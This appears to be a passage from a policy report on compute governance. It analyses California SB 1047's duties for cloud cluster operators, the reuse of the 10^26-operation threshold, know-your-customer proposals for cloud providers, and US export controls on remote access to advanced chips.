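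The bill's list of customer records also closely matches the order's. Both include the "means and source of payment", down to the customer's "virtual currency wallet or wallet address identifier". But the order's list comes from its provision on foreign hackers who rent American servers through resellers. The bill took a cybersecurity measure against foreigners and applied it to anyone who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model. Of SB 1047's cluster rules, only the definition of a cluster came from a rule on AI development.

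The bill applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered large modifications of such models. When a customer used enough computing power to train one, the cluster's operator needed written procedures to

- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
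- repeat both steps each time the customer came back for that much computing power;
- log the internet addresses and times at which the customer logged in to use or administer the machines;
- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request;
- be able to promptly shut down the machines on which the customer trained or ran models.

SB 1047 went well beyond the federal order, which only required owners to report on their own hardware. It would have made cluster operators regulatory intermediaries, though with modest powers and duties. The section on operators did not require them to refuse a customer or to alert the state unprompted. It required them to be able to shut a customer down but did not specify when they should.

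The bill was also vague about when the checks began. Any group of chips is "sufficient" to train a covered model if the customer has long enough, and the bill set no time limit. For example, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about eight years. Because the test was the amount of computing power, a company that used 100,000 chips only to answer users' questions would also have triggered the record-keeping requirement.

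The penalties were small for a large cloud provider. An operator risked up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. A developer whose violation caused harm, or an imminent threat to public safety, risked 10% of the cost of its training compute, or $14 million on a $140 million run. At the 10% margin assumed earlier, the operator would earn $14 million from the same customer, so a $50,000 penalty would give it little reason to turn the customer away. A university laboratory that rented a few hundred chips would normally have faced no checks. The bill therefore created little of the incentive that led banks to drop honest customers. However, the attorney general could also have sought damages from an operator, and after a disaster these might have been far larger than the penalty.

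### The objections and the veto

Trade groups objected to the cluster duties early on. In March 2024, a coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce complained of "questionable requirements" on cluster operators (CalChamber, 2024). SIIA, a software industry association, called them "intrusive". The fullest criticism came from CCIA, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, in a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill (CCIA, 2024). CCIA objected that operators would have to collect personal data and predict what a customer intended to do, and that developers would have to build a "kill switch".

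The complaint about prediction is weaker than it looks. The letter quoted a duty to predict whether a customer would "deploy" a covered model, but the bill that passed referred to training one. Few customers rent tens of thousands of linked chips for months, and an operator could ask them why. The bill also partly addressed the privacy complaint by letting operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of an individual's.

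SB 1047 would also have required operators to be able to shut down a customer's computing resources. Cloud providers can already suspend customers who don't pay, so this requirement would have added little. The harder problem is that an order to shut down a customer could cut off hospitals or utilities that rely on that customer's model. The bill would have required developers to consider such disruption to critical infrastructure before shutting down a model, but it didn't require the same of operators.

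NetChoice (2024), another trade group, criticised the $100 million test, which used the average market price of cloud computing. Large customers negotiate their own prices, so an average may not match what anyone pays. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 69 million H100-hours, which cost more than $100 million only if the average price is above $1.44 an hour. If the price fell below that, the same training run would no longer be covered. Operators would therefore have had to follow the market to know whether their duties applied. However, an average is easier to estimate than a rival's private discount.

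Most of the public argument was about developers. OpenAI was among the bill's opponents (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), former House speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "more hurtful than helpful", and Representative Zoe Lofgren worried that the original developer of an open model might be liable for what others did with it. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said California should probably pass the bill.

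The legislature kept most of the cluster duties despite the complaints. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that the bill's requirements were "not onerous". The version it examined also required operators to publish uniform prices, but the legislature dropped that duty before the final vote. It also expanded the shutdown power, which in the committee's summary covered only machines used to train a covered model, to cover machines that train or run any model under the customer's control.

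In his veto message, Newsom (2024) mentions compute providers only once, as "those providing the computing power", when he describes whom the bill would cover. He does not say whether they should have duties. His main objection is that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

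This was probably not the whole reason. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers models starting at 10^26 training operations, regardless of the setting in which they are used. SB 53 imposes much lighter duties on developers, so the weight of the vetoed bill's duties probably mattered to him at least as much as which models it covered. The veto ended the cluster duties along with the rest of the bill, but he never publicly rejected them on their merits.

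### How lawmakers reused 10^26

SB 53 covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations." The wording comes from Biden's order, and SB 1047 had also used it. New York then copied it from SB 53. Biden's staff wrote the figure as a placeholder, but it is now the threshold for frontier models in California and New York, almost two years after Trump revoked the order.

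SB 1047 and an early version of the RAISE Act included a financial test for coverage, a training cost of at least $100 million, according to CSIS. SB 53 replaced this with a test based on the developer's revenue, and New York followed, so falling chip rental prices no longer affect who is covered.

The Commerce Department reused the number in its export rule of January 2025, which also restricted chips. The rule required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for some allied countries. The same bureau had written the proposed reporting rule four months earlier, which probably explains the shared figure. Commerce abandoned the export rule in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, also starts at 10^26.

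The original reason for the 10^26 threshold no longer applies. The Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, as explaining that 10^26 was larger than any training run up to that point. The biggest models had used about 10^25, and he wanted tests to begin with the next generation, whose abilities nobody could predict. Models of that generation now exist. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the threshold every year. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 only has the Department of Technology offer guidance on the law's scope, so changing the threshold requires a new law.

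The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second didn't spread in the same way. California copied it into SB 1047 and Commerce kept it in the proposed reporting rule, but neither the bill nor the rule took effect. SB 53 still provides for a computing cluster, but one that the state would build for public use.

### Who the later laws bind

The nine frameworks that CSIS compared in 2026 show how unusual SB 1047 was:

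| Framework | Status in CSIS's comparison | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Developers, cluster operators, auditors |
| California SB 53 | Law | Developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Developers |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Bill | Developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Developers, outside evaluators |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Bill | Developers, outside evaluators |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary code under the AI Act | Developers that sign |
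| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary pledge | AI companies that signed |
| Anthropic's transparency framework | Company proposal | The largest developers |

Only SB 1047 puts duties on compute providers as such. CSIS writes that the bill would have put know-your-customer duties on developers too, but the text that passed puts them only on cluster operators.

Federal proposals have mostly followed the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, and CSIS finds that its section on frontier AI has the same core duties as the state laws on developers. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers. Other bills in Congress would affect cloud companies through trade controls. State legislatures have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, and CSIS compares only six, so one of the others could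 contain a duty on clusters.

In Europe, the most relevant proposal for cloud companies is the Cloud and AI Development Act. The European Commission announced it in April 2025 as part of a plan to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and reduce dependence on foreign clouds. It may well regulate compute providers, for instance on energy use or foreign ownership, but such duties would come from industrial policy and would not be evidence that the AI Act's rules on developers had spread. A duty that applied only when a customer used more than 10^25 operations to train a model would be much better evidence.

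### Why the cluster duties did not return

Lawmakers may have seen no need for cluster duties. California's attorney general can learn that OpenAI or Anthropic trains frontier models without a cloud provider's help. Customer checks mostly help find developers who hide, and many of those would be abroad, where a state has little power. In Brussels, the idea never reached the negotiations, so nobody had to lobby against it. CSIS lists provisions that lawmakers removed from SB 53 and the RAISE Act during negotiations, including compulsory outside evaluations and, in New York, a ban on releasing models that were too dangerous. Cluster duties are not on the list, which suggests that the sponsors left them out from the start.

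The alternative explanation is that industry opposition kept the cluster duties out. Wiener wrote both California bills, and the one he introduced after the veto put no duties on cluster operators. CSIS finds that state bills tend to lose their most controversial provisions before becoming law, and that the ones that pass mostly mirror what the industry already does. No newer bill in its comparison contains a kill switch provision. This explanation also fits if the duties were missing from the first draft, because a sponsor who has already lost a bill might well leave out a section that trade groups are certain to attack.

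Opposition probably explains the loss of the shutdown power better than the loss of the customer checks. This "kill switch" was among SB 1047's most controversial provisions, whereas the customer checks drew complaints mainly from trade groups, and the legislature passed them anyway. After the veto, a new bill still needed the governor's signature, and duties on cloud providers would have added opponents without doing much for a law built around what developers publish. Early drafts of SB 53 could help settle the matter. If Wiener deleted a section on computing clusters after meeting the trade groups, that would point strongly to opposition, but drafts that never had one would fit both explanations.

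## Cloud providers as checkers of their customers

SB 1047's customer checks had a federal counterpart. Since January 2021, the US government has wanted cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, at first only to catch hackers. Microsoft and several researchers later proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks as a way to oversee AI developers, and President Biden's order of October 2023 combined the two aims. The United States still has no general requirement for cloud providers to run such checks, but the proposals are detailed enough to show what a provider could and could not learn about a customer.

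### Borrowing a rule from banks

The most detailed early proposal was Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). It was meant to address the government's limited knowledge of who was training powerful models and a gap in the export controls on chips, which let a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip rent the same chip in a data centre abroad. The proposal therefore combined AI safety with trade control from the start. Egan and Heim also wanted to stop companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organisations, from renting large amounts of computing power without a licence.

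One argument for controlling chip rentals rather than sales is that a provider can reverse a rental by closing the customer's account the same day. It can also rent a customer a few chips while refusing to rent it ten thousand.

The checks would apply above a certain number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023, which would have covered only a handful of projects. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so anyone affected could afford the paperwork. They also expected few customers to be close to the threshold. That seems less true now that Epoch AI counts about fifteen models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

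Such a duty can go unenforced for years, as it did in banking. According to Egan and Heim, regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim therefore recommended penalties that cloud providers would notice, rewards for whistleblowers and a new unit in the Commerce Department with enough technical knowledge to question providers' reports.

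### Four roles

A year later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave compute providers four roles in AI regulation. Heim co-wrote both papers, so the second develops the first and isn't independent support for it.

As a **securer**, the provider protects the customer's model weights, data and algorithms from theft. It guards the building, updates the machines' built-in software and runs the firewalls, while the customer protects its own accounts and code. Heim and colleagues judged that this division of responsibility works against most opportunistic attackers if both sides are careful, but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers.

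As a **record-keeper**, the provider records who rented which machines and for how long, as it already does for billing. After an accident, investigators could use these records to find out who had trained or run the model.

A **verifier** tests a customer's claims. It might confirm the customer's identity, estimate how many computing operations the customer has used, or check that a customer who says it is only running a finished model isn't training a new one.

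An **enforcer** limits or cuts off computing power for customers that break the rules. Providers can easily close an account, but they usually can't block one particular model because they don't know which models a customer is running.

Record-keeping would change little for a large cloud provider. Enforcement is much more contentious, since a private company would be carrying out a public penalty. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a developer can lose access, a clear division of authority between government and industry, and a way to appeal. They treat reporting as a separate decision. A provider could keep its records private until it received a warrant, or the rules could require it to notify the government of every very large training run.

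### One large rental, step by step

An AI company that rents 20,000 H100 chips from a cloud provider for 60 days at $2 per chip-hour would pay about $58 million. It would have to negotiate an order of that size with a sales team, so the provider has time to check the customer before turning on access.

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a corporate customer gives the cloud provider proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of its directors. It also identifies its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it or own at least 25% of it. The provider checks this information against government registries and sanctions lists. It also asks in general terms what the computing power is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it.

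**Threshold test.** The provider then estimates how many operations the rental involves. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula:

operations = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second, and 60 days is 5,184,000 seconds. At 40% utilisation, the rental comes to

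10^15 × 0.4 × 5,184,000 × 20,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 operations.

This is 41% of the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, and about four times the EU's upper threshold of 10^25. It is roughly double the usual outside estimates for GPT-4, so Egan and Heim's original threshold would have covered it.

The provider keeps a running count of the customer's computation in case the customer extends the rental. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, this customer would trigger the warnings on days 73 and 116 and cross the threshold on day 145. If the customer hadn't completed the identity checks by then, the provider would cut off its access.

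Egan and Heim would have providers report customers above the threshold to the government only if they fit a "high-risk" profile, for instance because they are on a sanctions list, can't explain their funding or have ordered far more computing power than today's leading models need. An ordinary American start-up that crossed the threshold would appear only in the provider's own files.

If the customer broke the rules, the government could direct the provider to pause or end the rental. Heim and colleagues also describe milder steps, such as reducing the number of chips or stopping one task while regulators investigate.

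The result is only an estimate because it depends on the assumed utilisation. At 100% utilisation, the same 60 days would come to 1.04 × 10^26, just over the threshold. A rule based on the chips' theoretical maximum would therefore cover this rental, even though the computation actually performed would fall below the threshold. Heim and colleagues would use the theoretical maximum as a first filter and then refine the estimate with measurements from the hardware.

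The peak speed also matters. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At a peak of 10^15 operations per second each, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26, so they presumably assumed a slower chip or left a wide margin. Two providers could likewise calculate different totals for an identical rental unless the regulator published one official speed for each chip.

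A customer's total also includes experiments and corrections, which Egan and Heim note can bring a project to between two and four times the operations of the final run. A customer that has used 10^26 operations may therefore have used only 2.5 × 10^25 in the final run. Crossing the threshold is a good reason to question the customer, but it doesn't prove that a covered model exists.

### What the provider can see

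Heim and colleagues based their account of providers' knowledge on privacy policies, public documents and six interviews with commercial providers. The table condenses it.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be | Customers can fake much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most operations the customer could have used | One large run looks the same as several small ones |
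| Power use, traffic between machines | Usually | Whether the chips are working together, and roughly how hard | Patterns change with new chips and algorithms |
| Activity inside each chip, memory traffic | Sometimes | A closer count of operations | Some providers don't collect it |
| Code, training data, settings | No | Which model the customer is building, and from what | Providers don't normally have permission to look |

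A cloud provider could often guess what a customer is doing without reading its files, because large training runs look fairly distinctive. Tens of thousands of chips stay busy at a steady rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. A service that answers users' questions, by contrast, has to communicate over the internet all the time.

There is some evidence that software can make this guess. Heim and colleagues cite a study that used records of more than 3,000 computing jobs on AI chips to tell apart ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. But in such studies, researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify.

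Even 95% accuracy would be too low if a provider ran the software on every job. If 20 of 10,000 jobs were frontier training runs, software with a 5% error rate in both directions would correctly flag 19 of them and wrongly flag 499 other jobs. If the provider first used billing records to narrow the list to the 100 largest jobs, and all 20 training runs were among them, the software would wrongly flag only four. The crude count of chips and hours would therefore prevent most of the false flags.

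Cloud providers can't check much of what the developer laws require. A provider can help confirm that a company has used enough computing power to be a frontier developer, but it can't tell whether the company follows its safety framework, tested the model for dangerous abilities, or included in the training data the genetic sequences that triggered a lower threshold in Biden's order.

Confidential computing might eventually reveal some of this. Chips such as the H100 have a protected area that can produce a signed statement about the code or data inside without revealing the rest. A developer could use it to prove that it had run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) estimates that a related method for proving which model produced an answer is still two or three years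 from deployment.

### From hackers to AI training

The American rule began with an executive order that Donald Trump issued on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended and almost two years before ChatGPT was released. The order concerned "foreign malicious cyber actors" who used American infrastructure as a service, the legal term for rented servers and storage. It gave the Commerce Department six months to write rules requiring providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders (Edwards, 2021, *Executive Order Seeks to Prevent Use of IaaS Cloud Services*). The department could also restrict dealings with foreigners who used the servers for cyberattacks.

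Commerce missed the deadline. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, traces its later draft to a request for comments in September 2021. In 2023 the Biden administration again promised to carry out Trump's order, as part of its national cybersecurity strategy. The Cyber Policy Portal's entry for this task covers security practices at cloud providers, including which measures would qualify a provider for an exemption, and doesn't mention AI.

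Microsoft president Brad Smith called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on AI development in the company's 2023 report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Microsoft stood to gain because it already had a large compliance department, while smaller cloud providers would have found the checks harder to afford. Egan and Heim, who cite the report, welcomed Microsoft's support but wanted the government to bring in outside experts to keep the industry from controlling its own regulator.

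In October 2023 Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who used their servers to train a very large model, again defined by 10^26 operations. He relied on his emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, so the duty didn't extend to American customers. American developers had to report their own training runs under a different law.

On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which took its title from Trump's order on cyberattacks. The draft would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify every foreign customer, however small, and to report large AI training runs. Clifford Chance's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), a law firm's summary, described the draft as a measure against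 foreign hackers, with AI training as a particular concern.

Of the four roles, the draft mostly covered record-keeping and part of verification. Its enforcement powers were narrow. According to Heim and colleagues, the government could order a provider to restrict a customer or a whole country, but only because of a pattern of malicious cyber activity. It couldn't order a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that someone might misuse later.

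Industry reacted badly to the draft. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, wrote that it had "a number of fatal flaws" and would harm companies, users' privacy and national security. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a think tank focused on innovation, supported the aim but expected the measures to be ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported the draft's duty to check identities but asked Commerce to delay the other main duty, monitoring AI models, until allied countries had agreed to similar rules.

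The draft did not lead to a binding duty. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a letter in Issues in Science and Technology by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, still described cloud providers in spring 2026 as having no binding obligation to verify their customers. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the instruction behind the AI reports but left his own 2021 order in place. The customer checks in Commerce's November 2026 export rule have the narrower purpose of keeping restricted chips from Chinese developers.

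AI regulation explains only part of this history. The plan for identity checks fails the first test of a spillover, because it came more than two years before the first American rules on frontier developers. It would almost certainly exist even if nobody had worried about AI. The requirement to report training runs, by contrast, clearly came from AI policy, because it appeared in the same executive order as the developers' own reporting duties and used the same threshold.

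Concern about AI probably also sped up the identity checks. Commerce went almost three years after Trump's order without proposing a rule, then published one 91 days after Biden's order, which had set a 90-day deadline for the AI reports. But the AI clause lost its legal basis within a year of the draft. In the 2026 letter, the case for KYC is almost entirely about keeping American computing power from China.

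The accounting method came from AI safety research but has now been proposed for trade enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite Heim and colleagues for the method, would use it to audit how much computing power foreign clouds supply to customers if Commerce made a cap on that supply a condition of buying American chips.

### Developers that own their machines, and clouds that compete with them

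Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, so no outside provider can check them. Heim and colleagues would treat a developer's internal use of chips like a rental, with the same accounting and reports. They accept that the developer and provider would then be the same company, which might gain from a false report, so they add inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for large providers. Egan and Heim thought covering in-house computing would probably need a new presidential order.

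This answers only part of the objection. Without inspections, a company that keeps records on itself is only self-reporting, which state laws already require of developers. KYC mostly helps to find hidden developers, so it adds little for xAI, whose data centre in Memphis is publicly known.

Another problem is that some cloud providers compete with their customers. If Google has to ask Anthropic how it plans to use 20,000 chips, Google learns something about a rival's next model. If Google can also suspend Anthropic's account, it can delay that model. But Google and Amazon also own part of Anthropic, which gives them a reason to overlook its violations. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, opened an inquiry into such partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers.

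Heim and colleagues mainly address the risk of collusion, for which they propose outside scrutiny, independence rules and antitrust limits on the closest partnerships. The risk to customers that compete with their cloud provider may be smaller than it appears, since Google, for example, already knows how many chips Anthropic rents from it. A rule could limit the additional risk by barring Google's AI researchers from seeing the compliance files and letting only the regulator decide whether to suspend a customer.

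### Privacy, cost and customers with several clouds

The complaints about privacy and cost apply much more strongly to the draft rule than to a check limited to frontier developers. The draft covered every foreign customer, including a student with one small server. Heim and colleagues don't defend that duty and leave it out of their analysis. Their version would cover a few large companies, and privacy laws such as the GDPR protect information about people far more than information about companies.

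The cost per customer also depends on the threshold. A thorough investigation costing $100,000 would add less than 0.2% to a $58 million rental. Without a threshold, small accounts could become unprofitable, as in the banking example. Banks have to check nearly every customer, and Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022.

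The letter in Issues in Science and Technology responds to the fear of surveillance by pointing out that providers would share customers' identities with the government, not the content of their work, and compares this with banking. The comparison is less reassuring than intended, because banks also monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the government.

Foreign customers may object even to narrow checks. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. A European developer could also move to a cloud provider that doesn't report to the US government. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report on a foreign customer to that customer's own government, if it is a US ally. Such reporting would require the kind of agreement that Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted in place before any monitoring of AI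 models began.

Customers that use several cloud providers are harder to check, and developers have ordinary commercial reasons to use more than one. If three providers each supply 4 × 10^25 operations, each sees only 40% of the 10^26 threshold, although the total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds it. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information, much as banks do to detect fraud.

Competition law might forbid competing cloud providers from sharing customer details. Egan and Heim point out that US antitrust authorities have accepted companies sharing information about cybersecurity threats, and they recommend official guidance on whether the same reasoning applies to customer details. They also mention a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

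The combined total still wouldn't show whether the developer had trained one model or three. It would probably be simpler to ask the developer for a declaration covering all its cloud providers and have each confirm its part. Some customers will try to stay below any published threshold, so none of these proposals relies on customer checks alone.

### When running a model matters more than training it

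Both KYC proposals focus on training. Ansari argues that this misses a growing source of AI systems' power, because a finished model can often do better if it spends more time on each problem, tries many answers or uses other software. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that does more computing when someone uses it. The second developer would be at 1% of the threshold, because the thresholds in the EU and the United States count only training.

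Counting every operation wouldn't solve the problem, because a cloud provider could then have to investigate a company merely for having many users. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that it processes. A model that uses 10^11 parameters at a time therefore performs 2 × 10^11 operations per token and reaches 10^26 operations after 500 trillion tokens. A very popular service could process that many tokens without training anything.

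Ansari thinks the case for using cloud providers as intermediaries also applies to running models, but the checks would have to work differently. A developer that trains a model signs a few large contracts, while a company that sells access to one receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other software. If that company rents its servers, the cloud provider may know the company but none of its users. The seller would then have to check the users. The seller might be Anthropic or, when Amazon sells Claude through its own cloud, Amazon.

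Much of the basic technology exists. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control running models and finds that commercial technology already supports fifteen of them, including counting the tokens each customer uses and linking requests to an account. However, an account with a password and a credit card is far from a full identity check, and Ansari doesn't consider any of the twenty adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater repeated seven and agreed exactly on five.

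Monitoring at this level would intrude more on privacy than counting chip-hours, since individual requests can reveal what a person is working on or worried about. It would also miss models whose weights anyone can download, because users can run them on their own computers without a cloud provider.

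## Export controls on chips extended to rented computing power

The Commerce Department never finished its 2024 draft rule on cloud providers' foreign customers, but it has since used its chip export controls to require similar checks. Since November 2026, a company that ships advanced chips to a data centre abroad has had to find out who will rent them. Commerce took four years and several rules to reach this requirement, and lawyers still question whether it had the power to impose it.

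### Why renting a chip was not an export

American export rules cover goods, software and technology. Shipping a chip to Shanghai is an export and may need a licence. A company in Shanghai that rents the same chip in Malaysia only sends data there and gets results back. In 2009, the Commerce Department advised cloud providers that renting out computing power fell outside the rules because they were "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, quotes the advice and notes that cloud companies have widely relied on it.

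The first chip rules, in October 2022, covered chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips, but did not cover rentals. A designer could avoid the rules by slowing the links between chips. A year later Commerce replaced the link-speed test with one based on processing power per unit of chip area. It also effectively extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop China from buying through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

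The 2023 rule measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832.

The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but each number is half as long, so its TPP is the same. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity over number formats in Biden's reporting order. The main threshold for a restricted chip is a TPP of 4,800. The H100 has more than three times that.

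The 2023 rule also required a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company could no longer buy H100s for its own data centre in Singapore without a licence. But the rule did not mention a Singaporean company that bought the chips and rented them to the Chinese company.

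Many companies took advantage of this. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Chinese firms were renting Nvidia servers outside China from the large American clouds. By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, according to a legal commentary in the National Law Review (2026). Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, though Chinese companies had little need for smuggling when they could rent chips legally.

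### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence by default for advanced chips going to any country, but treated three groups of countries differently, according to a summary on Mondaq (2025). Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips without a licence. Most other countries could expect approval up to a national cap. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could expect a refusal.

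Orders totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s, were exempt. Large cloud companies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres around the world. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. A company with 100,000 controlled chips could therefore place up to 25,000 outside the United States and allied countries, but would have needed at least four countries to hold that many.

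Commerce had already created an authorisation for individual data centres in October 2024, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Under the later version, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, operators had to show that they could meet physical, cyber and personnel security standards, had no ties to military and intelligence users, and had a credible plan to respect human rights. This was a step towards controlling a service, because operators could get chips more easily by accepting conditions on how they ran the data centre afterwards.

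Most unusually, the rule required a licence to export the weights of unpublished frontier models, including some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. A cloud provider that copied such a model to a server in another country would have been exporting it. But companies from the United States and its allies could move weights freely except to embargoed countries, so Amazon could still have sold Claude from a data centre in Brazil.

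None of this took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), the department objected that the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged relations with other countries. The rule was not formally repealed until November 2026.

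Commerce issued guidance on rentals the same day. It warned that training models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for companies that supplied chips to cloud providers, a sign that the work might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A supplier that saw a red flag had to look more closely, but an ordinary commercial rental to a Chinese company still appeared to be legal.

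### Customer checks as a condition of selling the H200

The next rule on rentals came with a relaxation of the controls on chip sales to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the near-automatic refusal of licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips there. Commerce now considers each application individually if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies because it has the same TPP as the H100, but the newer B200 exceeds the limit with a TPP of about 36,000.

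Exporters have to meet a long list of conditions. Several protect American buyers. For instance, the total processing power of a chip model sent to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. Others concern the people who will use the chips remotely. The exporter must

- obtain a description of the Chinese buyer's customer checks and give it to Commerce;
- list any intended renters from China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela;
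- confirm that no military, intelligence or blacklisted user will get remote access;
- verify, if the buyer rents out the chips, that it will not pass model weights trained on them to anyone whom the licence application didn't name, unless Commerce agrees.

A data centre in Beijing that wants to buy 5,000 H200s has to run customer checks as a condition of the purchase. Commerce could require this without claiming any power over cloud services, because it was licensing a sale of goods and could refuse if it disliked the answers. The requirement is hard to enforce, because an American exporter can collect the Chinese buyer's written procedures, but neither the exporter nor Commerce can easily check who logs in two years later.

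The rule also kept Commerce's presumption of refusal for Chinese companies that wanted to install chips outside China, which had an odd result. Commerce could individually review an H200 for ByteDance in Beijing but would normally refuse the same chip for ByteDance in Malaysia. ByteDance could apparently still rent one in Malaysia without needing permission.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department addressed rentals directly in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which it announced on 16 November 2026 and put into force three days later. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but companies must comply in the meantime. The department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it.

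The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Restricted companies are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or one of 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the ratings of all the chips in a group. The commentary in the National Law Review works out how many chips cross the line:

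| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

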